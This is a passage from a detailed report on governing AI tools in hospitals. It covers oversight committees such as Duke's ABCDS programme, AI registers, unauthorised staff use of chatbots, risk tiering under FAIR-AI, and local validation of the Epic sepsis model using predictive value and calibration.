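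The framework's advice on which tools suit each model is also uneven. It recommends that hospitals with limited capacity concentrate on targeted tools that are lower-risk or critical to operations, but its example for these hospitals is the emergency triage tool, whose errors could delay treatment for a seriously ill patient. Scattered oversight seems better suited to a tool that forecasts bed numbers. A small hospital that wants a triage tool should probably get outside help with the review.

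A dedicated committee need not be permanent. Under the framework, its work is expected to move gradually into existing committees for privacy, cybersecurity and clinical governance as staff gain experience, perhaps under a chief AI officer. The most experienced hospitals could then have a structure similar to that of the least equipped, but with committees that have learned how to review AI.

### Duke Health's algorithm oversight

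Duke Health, an academic health system in North Carolina, has published much of the detail of how its dedicated algorithm oversight committee works. Its programme, Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support (ABCDS) Oversight, is a collaboration with Duke's medical school. Duke AI Health's *Duke Authors Introduce Framework for Clinical Algorithm Oversight*, a notice of a 2022 journal article, reports 52 algorithms under review. Duke AI Health's *The ABCDS Oversight Committee* lists three subcommittees under the main committee: regulatory, evaluation, and implementation and monitoring.

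The process runs as follows:

1. *Registration.* Teams must register every electronic algorithm that may affect patient care, according to Duke AI Health's *New Requirements For Algorithms that Involve Patient Care at Duke*. The rule covers formulas that clinicians agreed among themselves as well as machine learning.
2. *Triage.* The programme decides how much scrutiny the algorithm needs. The routes range from full committee evaluation, through a fast track, to no further review.
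3. *Development or selection.* The team builds or chooses the algorithm and tests it on past data.
4. *Silent evaluation.* The team runs a silent trial.
5. *Demonstration.* The team shows how the tool works in practice.
6. *Deployment.* The tool goes into general use, and monitoring continues.

The programme sets checkpoints along this path, and a team has to present evidence at each one. Duke Health's *Impact Potential Checkpoint* (2024), a draft fast-track form for an early checkpoint, asks for a full specification of any rule-based algorithm, including its inputs and weights. For a probabilistic model, a vendor's brief or other high-level documentation can be enough. This is realistic about what vendors will disclose, but reviewers may therefore get less information about probabilistic models, which are usually harder to inspect.

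Before a tool enters clinical use, Duke Health's *ABCDS Oversight Fast Track Evaluation of Real World Readiness* (2024) calls for a training plan, screenshots of the interface, and a fact sheet that users can find. The review committee may also require approval from a research ethics board. Once the tool is in use, Duke Health's *Sustained Impact Checkpoint* (2024) calls for a small clinical check, such as a review of patients' charts, and a report on performance, clinical impact and how many staff have adopted the tool. Many approval processes would end before this checkpoint, but here the owner must also show that people use the tool and that it is still useful.

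There is little evidence on what these reviews catch. *Translating ethical and quality principles for the effective, safe and fair development* presents Duke's written evaluation criteria and illustrates them with four technologies at different stages of review. It concludes that the process "can lead to" safer, fairer and more effective algorithms, and that standard criteria streamlined oversight. Duke Health's *Publications* page summarises the same article as showing improved safety, effectiveness and fairness. The article's more cautious wording is right, because four examples can show how a review works but not how often reviews find serious faults, how often they reject useful tools, or whether patients do better. Duke staff also wrote most of these accounts, including part of the white paper by Joyce and colleagues, whose co-author Nicoleta Economou directs the programme.

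Duke researchers Lin, Parrish and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support* that health systems and regulators are still identifying the best processes. Another hospital can reasonably borrow Duke's stages and forms, but it should count the changes its own reviews produce, since it can't predict these from Duke's publications.

### Building up capacity, and maturity models

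Few hospitals have Duke's staffing, so many will have to build their governance gradually. One Canadian hospital has applied the people, process, technology and operations (PPTO) framework to this task. Appointing a committee deals only with the people. Members also need a procedure to follow, software for testing and monitoring, and paid time for the work. Like the Melbourne study, this single-hospital case can show little more than that staff can use the framework.

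Maturity models are scales on which an organisation can rate its own progress. Hussein, Zink and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, propose one called the Healthcare AI Governance Readiness Assessment (HAIRA). It has five levels and rates each of them in seven areas, from organisational structure to monitoring. Two of the areas show how the levels differ:

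| Level | Who governs AI | How the organisation monitors it | Intended for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial | Existing leaders, with no formal structure | Responds to users' reports | Organisations starting to explore AI |
| 2. Defined | A basic committee of clinical and IT staff | Regular reviews with basic measures | The ideal minimum for any system with AI in use |
| 3. Established | A multidisciplinary committee with defined roles | Set measures, with thresholds for action | Community and regional health systems |
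| 4. Advanced | An executive AI officer and specialised subcommittees | Real-time monitoring with automated alerts | Major academic centres |
| 5. Leading | A centre of excellence that influences industry standards | Analytics that try to predict problems | Top academic and research institutions |

An organisation's overall level is the highest one at which it meets the minimum standard in all seven areas. A hospital with an excellent committee and poor monitoring therefore gets a low rating. This rule is sensible because strength in one area can't make up for a missing control in another. Even a good original review no longer helps if nobody notices that the discharge tool has begun to invent doses. A hospital can also rate departments separately, so radiology might be at Level 4 while the system is at Level 2 overall.

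The scale has some small problems that a trial in real hospitals might have exposed. Hussein and colleagues say that a site with no monitoring stays at Level 2, but Level 2 requires regular performance reviews, so a site without any should fall to Level 1. In-house development is another of the seven areas, and Level 3 includes basic development capabilities. On a strict reading, a hospital that carefully governs the tools it buys but builds none could never rise above Level 2. Building AI is a different skill from governing it, so a hospital should not start a development team just to improve its score.

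The article that introduced HAIRA reports no results that validate it. Hussein and colleagues derived the levels by coding recommendations from published frameworks (35 according to the abstract, 29 according to the results). They did not test whether different assessors would give a hospital the same rating, or whether hospitals at higher levels have fewer patient safety events. They recommend randomised trials of governance frameworks. For now, a hospital can use the levels to find gaps, but a board should not treat a move from Level 2 to Level 3 as proof that patients are safer.

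### Accountability that nobody holds

A hospital can have a committee, a checklist and a good maturity rating and still have what Agyei calls an accountability vacuum around a particular tool. *Trustworthy Augmented Intelligence in Health Care* describes accountability for AI as "diffused among the multiple stakeholders" who design, develop, deploy and oversee it. These groups differ in their expertise, goals and ideas of what professional conduct requires. Joyce and colleagues likewise find that clear accountability for individual tools is often lacking in practice.

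The gap may not show until something changes. Suppose the discharge tool's vendor releases an update that shortens the medication section. The vendor tells the contracts manager, who regards it as a technical matter. IT installs the update and assumes the ward has agreed to it. The ward doctors notice shorter summaries and assume the committee approved them. Everyone has behaved reasonably, but no one has checked whether the summaries still list every drug.

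Duke gives every AI tool a clinical owner and a model owner. If a safety report involves the tool, both join the review and carry out the repairs. This covers the clinical and technical sides, but the two owners can disagree. For example, the clinical owner may want a discharge tool turned off tonight, while the model owner thinks a corrected version will be ready by morning. The hospital therefore also needs to specify who makes the final decision, whether that is one of the owners or someone else. Joyce and colleagues add that hospitals must reassign accountability when people change jobs. Otherwise, the register may still name a consultant who left two years ago.

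### Committees that become queues

A committee can also fail by being slow. One that meets monthly and reviews three tools each time can review 36 a year. If 60 arrive in that year, 24 will still be waiting at the end of it, which is eight months' work. Approved tools add to the load when they come back for scheduled reviews or after major updates. Delay harms patients if a waiting tool would have helped them, and it tempts staff to use products that nobody has reviewed.

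The Alfred framework sends a proposal to full review if the tool processes identifiable or sensitive data, runs on the hospital's systems, or needs the hospital's resources. Nearly every clinical tool would meet at least one of these criteria, so they won't do much on their own to shorten the queue. A hospital also has to vary the depth of review with the risk, as the framework recommends elsewhere.

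At Bryan Health, a US health system, a small workgroup decides which proposals need review by all five specialist groups: clinical, IT and security, legal and compliance, quality, and data analytics. Each group has its own 12 questions, so a full review involves 60. The workgroup then combines the findings into a single risk profile for the team introducing the tool. Joyce and colleagues present this as a way to be thorough without holding up deployment, but they give no waiting times, so it is hard to tell how well it works. Duke has tried to simplify how proposals are submitted. According to *Duke Health Tightens AI Governance, Scales Pilots* (2025), it has a single intake for all technology decisions, so staff don't have to work out which committee to approach, and it adds further oversight when AI is involved.

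Organisations could also take routine decisions out of meetings. *AEGIS*, a proposed system for overseeing medical AI that changes over time, compares a model's results with preset thresholds and assigns one of four outcomes: approval, conditional approval, clinical review or rejection. The paper contrasts this with Duke's reliance on committee review and periodic human monitoring. Automatic rules could save a committee from discussing every minor update to a sepsis model, but they would be less useful for the discharge tool, because someone still has to read its drafts. People would also still have to choose the thresholds and be accountable for them.

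### Conflicts of interest

The people who know most about a tool often want it to succeed. A doctor who has spent a year developing a model may find it hard to recommend switching it off, even with no money at stake. This is the main reason for separating the deployment team from its overseers. Joyce and colleagues want the two teams to have no members in common "if possible". It may not be possible at a small hospital, where the only person who understands the model may also have installed it. A reviewer from another hospital could then check the model. The Alfred framework allows for such outside advice, with the co-ordinator recording its source and the reasons for seeking it.

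Separate teams still share the interests of their institution. On its readiness form, Duke asks, where relevant, for plans to commercialise algorithms developed there. Duke therefore reviews algorithms from which it may profit if other hospitals adopt them. Asking for the plans discloses this interest, but outside review of those algorithms would be a stronger safeguard. Hospitals without their own experts may depend on a commercial supplier for advice, and Hussein and colleagues warn that for-profit advisers have conflicts of their own.

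The Alfred form covers conflicts of interest among decision makers as well as the project team, including shares, consulting work, advisory roles and intellectual property. A declaration is useful only if the committee acts on it. The simplest rule is that a person with a stake in the tool may answer questions but must leave before the committee decides.

### Patients, nurses and frontline staff

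Committees also tend to leave out people affected by their decisions. Hussein and colleagues report that the literature generally recommends including patients on the governing body alongside clinicians, data scientists, lawyers and ethicists. They also cite a study of predictive analytics programmes in large health systems, which found that most involved data scientists and physicians but few included leaders of clinical operations or experts in improving everyday processes. A group without them could judge a model's accuracy well but miss that its alerts arrive during the nurses' shift handover.

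The Alfred framework places patients and nurses, as end users, among its consultative roles, which a committee calls on when it sees a need. Chief nursing officers and nurse managers can be core members, but nurses who will use the tool at the bedside are only consulted. This can be justified on practical grounds, because a patient may have little to add to a discussion of server security, and hospitals struggle to release ward nurses for meetings. But the core members decide when a tool raises a question for patients, and they may not recognise one. A patient could have asked early on whether anyone reads the discharge summary aloud to people who can't read it.

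The US National Academy of Medicine's AI code of conduct also lacked explicit nursing representation, according to Duke Health's summary of an article by Michael Cary and colleagues. Cary's group wants health systems to put nurses in leadership positions on AI, which gives them more influence than asking for their comments. Duke's own committee includes nursing leaders.

In New Zealand, Te Whatu Ora Waitematā, the public health service for north and west Auckland, built representation into its governance from the start. Hussein and colleagues' review cites a 2023 account of this work by Whittaker and colleagues. The service prioritised the voice of Māori, the country's Indigenous people, which it regarded as part of honouring Te Tiriti o Waitangi, the 1840 treaty between Māori and the British Crown. It also prioritised the needs of patients and their families, and tested its process on real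 proposals. Because Māori participation rests on a treaty relationship, it does not depend on a committee first deciding that a particular tool affects Māori.

A seat on a committee does not guarantee influence, especially for one patient among a dozen professionals. The Alfred framework recommends recording whom the hospital consulted about each tool and whether their input informed the final decision. After a year, a hospital could use that record to see whether objections from patients, nurses or community representatives had changed any decisions.

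## Registering AI tools and sorting them by risk

A committee can only review tools it knows about. With an up-to-date AI register, the IT department could have looked up which version of the discharge tool the committee had approved, and whom to ask, before installing the update that shortened the medication section.

### What goes in the register

The register template in Alfred Health's *AI healthcare governance framework* has 22 fields, from the tool's name to a plan for retiring it. The table below shows the most important information for any register, with invented entries for the discharge tool.

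| Field | Example entry | What staff can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Drafts discharge summaries on adult medical wards | Notice when another department starts using the tool |
| Version | 3.2, approved in May | See whether an update needs review |
| Users | Doctors on four wards | Train them, and warn them of a fault |
| Owner | A ward consultant, with an IT analyst for technical matters | Find the person who answers for the tool |
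| Approval conditions | A doctor checks every drug and dose before signing | Audit whether this happens |
| Risk tier | Moderate | Decide how closely to review and monitor the tool |
| Next review | November | Spot reviews that are overdue |

The Alfred template lacks two of these. It has no field for users, and it records the team that proposed the tool, who may not be the people accountable for it now. It does have a useful field for whether the AI is built into another system. Without that field, a hospital might record its EHR as one product and overlook a dozen AI features within it. Each use should have its own entry, because the same model carries much more risk when drafting a prescription than when drafting a staff newsletter.

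### How tools end up outside it

Many AI tools now arrive in updates to software the hospital already owns. Epic, a major US supplier of EHRs, had more than 150 AI features in development for 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review. In October 2025 Parkview, a US health system, switched on 18 of Epic's generative AI features at once for all its providers. Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI pilot era is over for health systems* reports that Parkview treated this like the launch of a new record system, with training for each department. A hospital that treated it as a routine software update might have registered none of the 18. Health IT leaders quoted in DHInsights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026) say that committees review newly bought AI but not AI that switches on inside existing business software.

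In Victoria, Australia, public health services should re-evaluate existing software as a new product if it gains an AI function, under the Victorian Department of Health's *Standards for the use of AI in Victorian Public Health Services* (2026). One of the department's examples is a portal for patients recovering from surgery. It used to store information, but an update adds an algorithm that warns doctors when a patient is deteriorating, which changes the portal's purpose and possibly its legal status. The rule works only if someone reads the release notes, so a hospital could have its IT department keep new AI features off until they are in the register.

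Staff also build their own tools. Stanford has its own EHR assistant, ChatEHR, and Epic plans an "Agent Factory" in which customers can build automations, according to the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026). A tool built in-house has no purchase order or contract, so the procurement office never sees it. The builder may not think of it as a product, especially if it began as a way to save one team an hour a week.

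Public chatbots are the hardest tools to register, because a doctor can use one on a personal phone without the hospital buying or installing anything. Pungitore and Mosier (2026), in *Assessment of Non-Institutional AI Tool Usage Among Clinicians*, found that 43 of 44 respondents at a medical school and hospital in Arizona had done work with AI tools that their institution did not provide. However, only about 2.2% of those invited answered, and people interested in AI were probably more likely to do so. The survey shows that such use exists there but is weak evidence of how common it is.

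In the UK, 69% of 305 respondents to a Royal College of Physicians survey used personal access to ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot for clinical questions, and 21% used a personal "ambient" tool, which listens to a consultation and drafts the note. Digital Health's *70% of doctors say EPR integration is main barrier to AI adoption* dates the survey to June 2025. Family doctors reported much less personal use, at 15% of the 2,108 who answered AI questions in a 2025 survey described in the Royal College of General Practitioners' *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work*. Clinical Services Journal's article of the same title reports that 11% used only tools they had obtained themselves and 4% also used tools from their practice.

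Wolters Kluwer (2026) surveyed 518 US health professionals and administrators in December 2025. Of these, 40% had encountered an unauthorised AI tool at work, nearly 20% had used one, and 10% had used one for direct patient care. Wolters Kluwer sells approved clinical software, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

These rates differ partly because the surveys asked different questions. The Arizona survey counted the use of any tool that the institution did not provide, even for writing emails, while Wolters Kluwer asked people to admit to using unauthorised tools. The family doctors' survey is the largest and separates practice-provided tools from the rest, but it does not cover hospitals. A hospital can safely assume that some of its staff use unapproved AI, but it would have to survey them, preferably anonymously, to learn how many.

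A health organisation should also ask why staff use unauthorised AI tools. In *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care*, Petersson, Irgang and colleagues (2026) analysed written answers from 357 Swedish physicians who used AI, collected in late 2023 and early 2024. The unauthorised tool was usually ChatGPT, on a personal account and device. Physicians used it for second opinions on rare cases, for letters to patients and to keep up with research, and some said it made up for gaps in their hospital's own systems. In a commentary on this study, *Shadow AI and the Limits of Institutional Agility*, Rader and Brownstein (2026) argue that prohibition alone will not work, and that staff quietly bypass an approval process that is too slow. They add that even well-resourced hospitals struggle to keep pace with new tools.

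Organisations can also offer staff a safer alternative. *Utilization of a HIPAA-compliant large language model chatbot* describes a US children's hospital that launched an internal chatbot in November 2023 so that employees could work with patient information in a secure environment. This addresses privacy, but the chatbot can still give a wrong dose, so it needs a register entry with limits on clinical use, like any other tool.

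### Intake, step by step

Once someone reports a tool, the hospital has to decide how much scrutiny it needs. The Alfred framework begins with its three gating questions, on sensitive data, hospital systems and hospital resources. A yes to any of them sends the project to the committee, and the answer for the discharge tool is yes to all three. If every answer is no, the project goes through the hospital's ordinary research or quality improvement channels.

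The project team then answers a set of intake questions:

1. *What is it?* The team gives the tool's name, version, developer and lead contact, and its stage of development, from early idea to live use.
2. *Where will it work, and what will it do?* A tool might support clinical decisions in the emergency department or plan staffing in an office.
3. *How much clinical risk does it carry?* The form suggests "low" for a tool that only informs and has no direct effect on patients, "moderate" for one that informs care but leaves the judgement to a clinician, and "high" for autonomous or high-risk decisions.
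4. *What could raise the risk?* The team states whether the output directly influences care, whether staff will use it for decisions in real time, and whether it needs identifiable health data or a connection to other systems.
5. *What reviews has it had?* These include research ethics, privacy and cybersecurity.

The answers determine whether the proposal gets a basic, targeted or full review, and the form needs to show only the checklist questions for that level. The framework has no formula for combining the answers, so each hospital must set its own thresholds. It also uses "full review" for everything that meets one of the gating criteria, which seems to rule out a basic review. The sensible reading is that the gating questions determine whether the committee sees a tool, and the intake questions determine how many questions the committee asks. The committee should also check the team's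 risk rating, since "high-risk decisions" does little to define high risk.

The Victorian Department of Health's *Governance Models for AI Solutions in Victorian Public Health Services* (2026) starts instead with whether a tool merits a review at all. The tool must address a defined problem that would need solving even if the AI did not exist, and it must offer a plausible and measurable benefit. The service must also be able to afford the tool and deliver it. A proposal that fails any of these tests goes no further, and one without an accountable owner has to wait until it has one. This could spare a busy committee from reviewing products that nobody needs.

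Staff then answer six risk questions about each proposal that passes. The questions cover medical device status, clinical tasks, decisions that people used to make, direct contact with patients, new flows of patient data, and software that updates itself. Staff can answer "unsure", which prompts early advice from the relevant specialists. The department endorses the Alfred checklist for higher-risk tools.

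### Risk tiers and the FAIR-AI framework

A risk tier should reflect four things. *Severity* is how bad the harm could be if the tool is wrong, and *likelihood* is how often that harm would happen. *Autonomy* is how much the tool does before a person checks it. *Reversibility* is whether staff could notice an error and undo its effects in time.

Likelihood depends on volume as well as accuracy. If the discharge tool makes a dangerous medication error in one draft in 2,000, a doctor might use it for years without seeing one. A hospital with 40,000 discharges a year would have about 20 such errors annually. If doctors catch nine in ten before signing, about two a year would still reach a family doctor.

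Averaging the scores for each risk factor can hide the factor that matters. Suppose a hospital scores each factor from 1 to 5 and classifies a tool as low risk if its average is below 2.5. A dosing tool that could kill a patient gets 5 for severity. It rarely errs (1), a pharmacist checks its output (1), and an antidote works if staff give it quickly (2). The average is 2.25, so the hospital classifies the tool as low risk.

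Wells, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *A practical framework for appropriate implementation and review of artificial intelligence (FAIR-AI)*, rejected a composite score partly for this reason and partly because hospitals rarely have the data to calculate one reliably. They developed FAIR-AI at a large US health system after a literature review, interviews with 23 people (five of them patients) and a half-day workshop with 33 experts. In FAIR-AI, a data scientist and the tool's business owner work out the worst plausible outcome and decide whether the harm would be minor. If not, they ask whether the surrounding workflow controls the risk well enough.

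The process starts with ten screening questions, and a tool is low risk only if every answer is no. The questions cover more than minor harm, damage to patients' trust, the use of characteristics such as race, and decisions that could differ between groups. They also cover sensitive settings (birth, end of life, consent and mental capacity), sensitive data such as recordings, and decision support for diagnosis, treatment, billing or employment. The rest are whether the output is hard to understand, whether monitoring needs advanced expertise, and whether the reviewer has any other significant concern. A single yes leads to an in-depth review, where discussion may show that the answer was mistaken.

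| FAIR-AI tier | When it applies | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Minor harms that users would notice, and no concerns at screening | No further FAIR-AI review | The owner confirms at regular intervals that the use, data and benefits remain as approved |
| Moderate | More serious harms or concerns, but with adequate safeguards | In-depth review by the data scientist and owner | The same, with a check on each risk the review found |
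| High | Possible significant harm, unresolved concerns, or too little evidence | In-depth review, then the AI governance committee, which may allow use under high-risk conditions, limit it to a pilot or study, or refuse | The same, plus a label summarising the tool and its review, and regular training for users |

A single "high" answer in the in-depth review makes the whole tool high risk, so better answers elsewhere can't offset a serious problem. The high tier also includes tools that may be safe but lack evidence, which is why the committee's options include a pilot. About half of the tools reviewed since FAIR-AI began have been rated low risk. That has presumably saved the committee a lot of time, but Wells and colleagues do not report whether any of those tools later caused harm.

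### Sorting four tools

The four tools below are hypothetical, and the tiers are one reasonable set of answers.

| Tool | Severity and likelihood | Autonomy | Reversibility | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed-demand forecast for managers | A ward may be short of staff for a shift; errors are frequent but usually small | A manager decides | Good: managers can call in staff | Low |
| Discharge tool | A wrong dose could do serious harm; rare in any one draft | A doctor edits and signs | Good before signing, poor once the letter has gone | Moderate |
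| Sepsis alert | A missed case can be fatal; false alarms are likely | A clinician decides, but may rely on the alert | Poor: lost hours of treatment don't come back | High |
| Chatbot that answers patients' questions about symptoms | False reassurance could delay emergency care; likelihood unknown | No one checks the reply first | Poor: staff may never learn of the error | High |

The bed forecast could fail FAIR-AI's screening, even though it looks easy to classify. Reviewers should answer yes to the screening question about differences between groups if the tool addresses a problem where disparities exist, such as access to health-care resources. In some hospitals, a forecast of total beds doesn't lead to patients being treated differently, but in others managers use it to decide whose operation to postpone. Reviewers therefore need to find out how managers use the forecast.

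The disagreement over the discharge tool comes from FAIR-AI itself. Under one in-depth question, a tool is high risk if it could have a significant negative effect on patients, but under another it is moderate risk if the workflow adequately controls harms that are more than minor. A reviewer who considers a wrong dose before taking the doctor's check into account will answer "high", while one who takes the check into account first will answer "moderate". An ambient version would be even harder to classify. The in-depth review treats recording individuals as high risk, so on a literal reading every ambient scribe is high risk, even if the patient agrees to the recording and the doctor corrects each line. Yet Wells and colleagues describe tools that influence documentation under human review as typically moderate risk.

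The sepsis alert fits the Alfred form's example of moderate risk, a tool that "informs care but requires clinician judgment". Under FAIR-AI it would be high risk unless the hospital had good evidence of its benefits and of its performance in similar places. The chatbot's supplier might call it "informative only" and tick "low" on the Alfred form. That rating would be fair for a chatbot that gives visiting hours, but not for one that tells a patient whether chest pain can wait.

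Published schemes disagree too. *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?* rates Consent-GPT, a proposed chatbot that would take patients through consent to a procedure, as moderate risk, while FAIR-AI treats any involvement in consent to treatment as high risk. The practical difference is smaller than the labels suggest, because the first scheme still calls for human oversight and approval from a research ethics committee. Hospitals comparing tiers across schemes should therefore compare what each tier requires.

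Wells and colleagues accept that different reviewers may reach different results and that some questions may need rewording. A hospital could easily check how often reviewers differ by having two people sort the same ten tools separately. Where they disagree, the committee can use the higher tier until it decides which is right.

### Tools that the sorting misses

The gating questions can let a dangerous use through. Suppose a junior doctor types a child's weight into a public chatbot on a personal phone and asks for a drug dose, without giving a name. The answer to all three questions is no, because the chatbot receives no identifiable data, runs on no hospital system and needs no hospital resources, but the dose could be ten times too high. The questions mainly detect risks to the organisation's data and infrastructure. Adding a fourth, "Could the output affect a patient's care?", would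 close most of this gap while adding little to the committee's workload, since nearly all other clinical tools already go to the committee.

Victoria goes further and requires a minimum review of every AI tool, whatever its risk. In one of the Victorian Department of Health's cases, a clinician uses a public chatbot to research treatment for a rare condition. This is acceptable if the health service has approved the use, protects sensitive information, and makes sure the clinician checks the findings against other sources before acting on them. The health service can't apply these safeguards if it doesn't know about the chatbot, so staff also need a quick way to ask for approval.

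AI tools labelled "administrative" can still affect care. Billing and scheduling were the fastest-growing uses of predictive AI in US hospitals between 2023 and 2024, according to the federal health IT office, ONC. A scheduling tool might double-book the slots of patients it predicts will miss appointments. If patients who depend on unreliable buses miss more appointments, they will also be the ones left waiting when everyone turns up. FAIR-AI partly guards against this by sending billing, coding and employment tools to in-depth review, but a scheduling tool would have to trigger one of the broader questions about harm or differences between groups. Victoria's standards accept that non-clinical AI may pose a lower direct risk, but health services must still validate it locally, train and register its users, and record its approved purpose.

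A tool's risk tier can be correct at first and become wrong as its use spreads. The Victorian Department of Health warns that a tool that proves useful in one setting may be used in others that nobody assessed. The bed forecast, for example, might start as a staffing aid and later be used to justify sending patients home early. Products can also gain new functions. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's AI scribe goes live as EHR giant touts strong adoption* reports that Epic's ambient scribe drafts the note and also queues up orders based on the conversation. A hospital that approved a scribe only to write notes would need to review the ordering function separately. In Victoria, a scribe that begins to suggest diagnoses or treatments also needs reassessment under stricter standards.

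FAIR-AI relies on the business owner to confirm regularly that staff still use the tool as approved. An owner in one department may confirm this without knowing that another department has started using the tool. The IT department can check by comparing the tool's login records with the users and purpose in the register. If the discharge tool is approved for four adult wards and the logs show 30 drafts a week from paediatrics, the owner can ask why, and the committee can review that use or stop it.

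## Testing a tool on local patients before use

A committee reviewing a sepsis alert will usually have evidence from other hospitals, but that evidence may not apply to its own hospital, which may treat sicker patients, run blood tests at different times, or record the same observation in another part of the EHR. Its doctors may also define sepsis differently. Local validation tests how well the tool works despite these differences. In 2024 about 71% of US hospitals with machine learning in their EHRs tested all or most of their models for accuracy, as Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) report in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*.

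### How often an alert is right

Suppose a hospital tries a tool on 10,000 past admissions, 500 of which (5%) involved the condition it predicts. The tool flags 400 of these 500, so its *sensitivity* is 80%. Of the 9,500 admissions without the condition, it correctly raises no alert for 8,550, so its *specificity* is 90%. The other 950 get false alerts. The *positive predictive value* is the share of all alerts that are correct, which is 400 out of 1,350, or about 30%.

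The predictive value depends on prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition:

Predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

If the same tool goes to a hospital where only 2% of patients have the condition, the results change even though the sensitivity and specificity do not:

| Prevalence | Cases in 10,000 admissions | True alerts | Missed cases | False alerts | Predictive value |
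|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 400 | 100 | 950 | About 30% |
| 2% | 200 | 160 | 40 | 980 | About 14% |

A vendor could truthfully quote 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity to both hospitals, but six in seven alerts would be false at the second. Sensitivity and specificity can also differ between hospitals, so the second hospital should measure them again.

If a tool gives a percentage risk, the hospital should also check its *calibration*, which is how closely predicted risks match what happens. About 20 in every 100 patients given a 20% risk should turn out to have the condition. Vendors often quote a different figure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition above one without it. A perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Because the AUROC measures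 only how well a model ranks patients, halving every predicted risk would leave it unchanged but ruin the calibration. The hospital also can't work out from the AUROC how many alerts to expect, because that depends on the score chosen as the alert threshold.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at the University of Michigan published a test of it on 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan team measured 0.63. At the threshold they studied, the model flagged 18% of all stays but only 33% of those with sepsis (its sensitivity). Its specificity was 83%. Its positive predictive value was 12%, so staff would have had to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The model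 flagged a patient with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time in only 183 cases.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh gives two reasons for the gap. Epic had trained the model on cases billed as sepsis, and billing practices vary between hospitals. It had also dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Antibiotics were also among the model's inputs, so it could score well by detecting treatment that doctors had already begun. The Michigan team excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted.

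Epic disputed the findings, Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong and attributed the disagreement to how each side defined sepsis and its timing. The Michigan definition is more useful to a hospital deciding whether to switch the alert on, because an alert can't speed up antibiotics that the patient has already been given.

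Later tests of the first version gave similar results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies and obtained an AUROC of 0.65. In one of those studies, AUROCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals in a single network, so a result from one hospital may not apply to another even in the same network. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the alert lacked meaningful sensitivity in two county emergency departments and had specificity similar to that of a random alert.

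In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can fine-tune on their own records. By Epic's own count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which reports these counts, tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The new version did better than the old one at every site, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92. With the threshold set at each site to catch 60% of cases, its positive predictive value was between 13% and 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version.

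The four sites needed very different thresholds to reach 60% sensitivity. On the model's scale of 0 to 100, the threshold was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that started with 25, the threshold Epic recommends for a first evaluation, would catch fewer than 60% of cases if its patients resembled Michigan's, and more than 60%, but with extra false alerts, if they resembled Emory's.

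The 60% sensitivity figure makes the model look better than it is. Following Epic's advice, the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, which removed 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If the hospital counts those cases as missed, as a doctor would, the model's sensitivity there falls to about 42%.

A tool's measured performance also depends on whether it is judged per hospital stay or per prediction. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) examined the second version at three hospitals near Boston, without local fine-tuning. When they took one score per stay, the AUROC was 0.86 and the predictive value 14.5%. When they judged each hourly score by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and the predictive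 value to 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one. Wong and colleagues saw a smaller drop, perhaps because their sites had fine-tuned the model. The per-stay figures suit a hospital that wants to put patients on a watch list once per stay, while the hourly figures are closer to what a nurse experiences when alerts arrive all night.

Hospitals often silence repeat alerts to reduce this burden. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of silence after each alert, the AUROC dropped to 0.53, little better than chance. An early false alarm could suppress a later correct one. A hospital should therefore test the alert with the silencing rules it plans to use.

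### A good average with a bad result inside it

The first hospital's tool caught 400 of 500 cases, a sensitivity of 80%. Suppose that 100 of those 500 patients belong to one group, such as people who speak little English, and that the tool caught 65 of them. It then caught 335 of the other 400. Its sensitivity was 65% in that group and about 84% in the other patients, a gap that the overall figure does not show.

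With 100 cases in the smaller group, the tool's true sensitivity for that group could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 74%. The gap is still too large to put down to chance. If the hospital had seen only 20 such cases and the tool had caught 13, the sensitivity would again be 65%, but the plausible range would be 43% to 82%. With so few cases, the tool might be dangerous for this group or nearly as good as for everyone else. The two results would look identical in a report that lists only percentages, so the committee should ask for the number of cases in every group. The total number of patients is less informative, because only those with the condition count towards sensitivity.

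When a hospital has too few cases, it can add cases from earlier years. It can also record that it does not know whether there is a difference, which is better than writing "no difference found".

### Why fairness measures conflict

*Equality of opportunity* means that a tool has equal sensitivity across groups, so it misses the same share of true cases in each. *Predictive parity* means that an alert is equally likely to be right in each group, and *demographic parity* means that the tool flags the same share of each group. *Operationalizing fair AI in healthcare* describes these as distinct and sometimes competing ideas of fairness. The hypothetical triage tool's predictive values of 69% and 50% are an example of this conflict, which the formula for predictive value explains.

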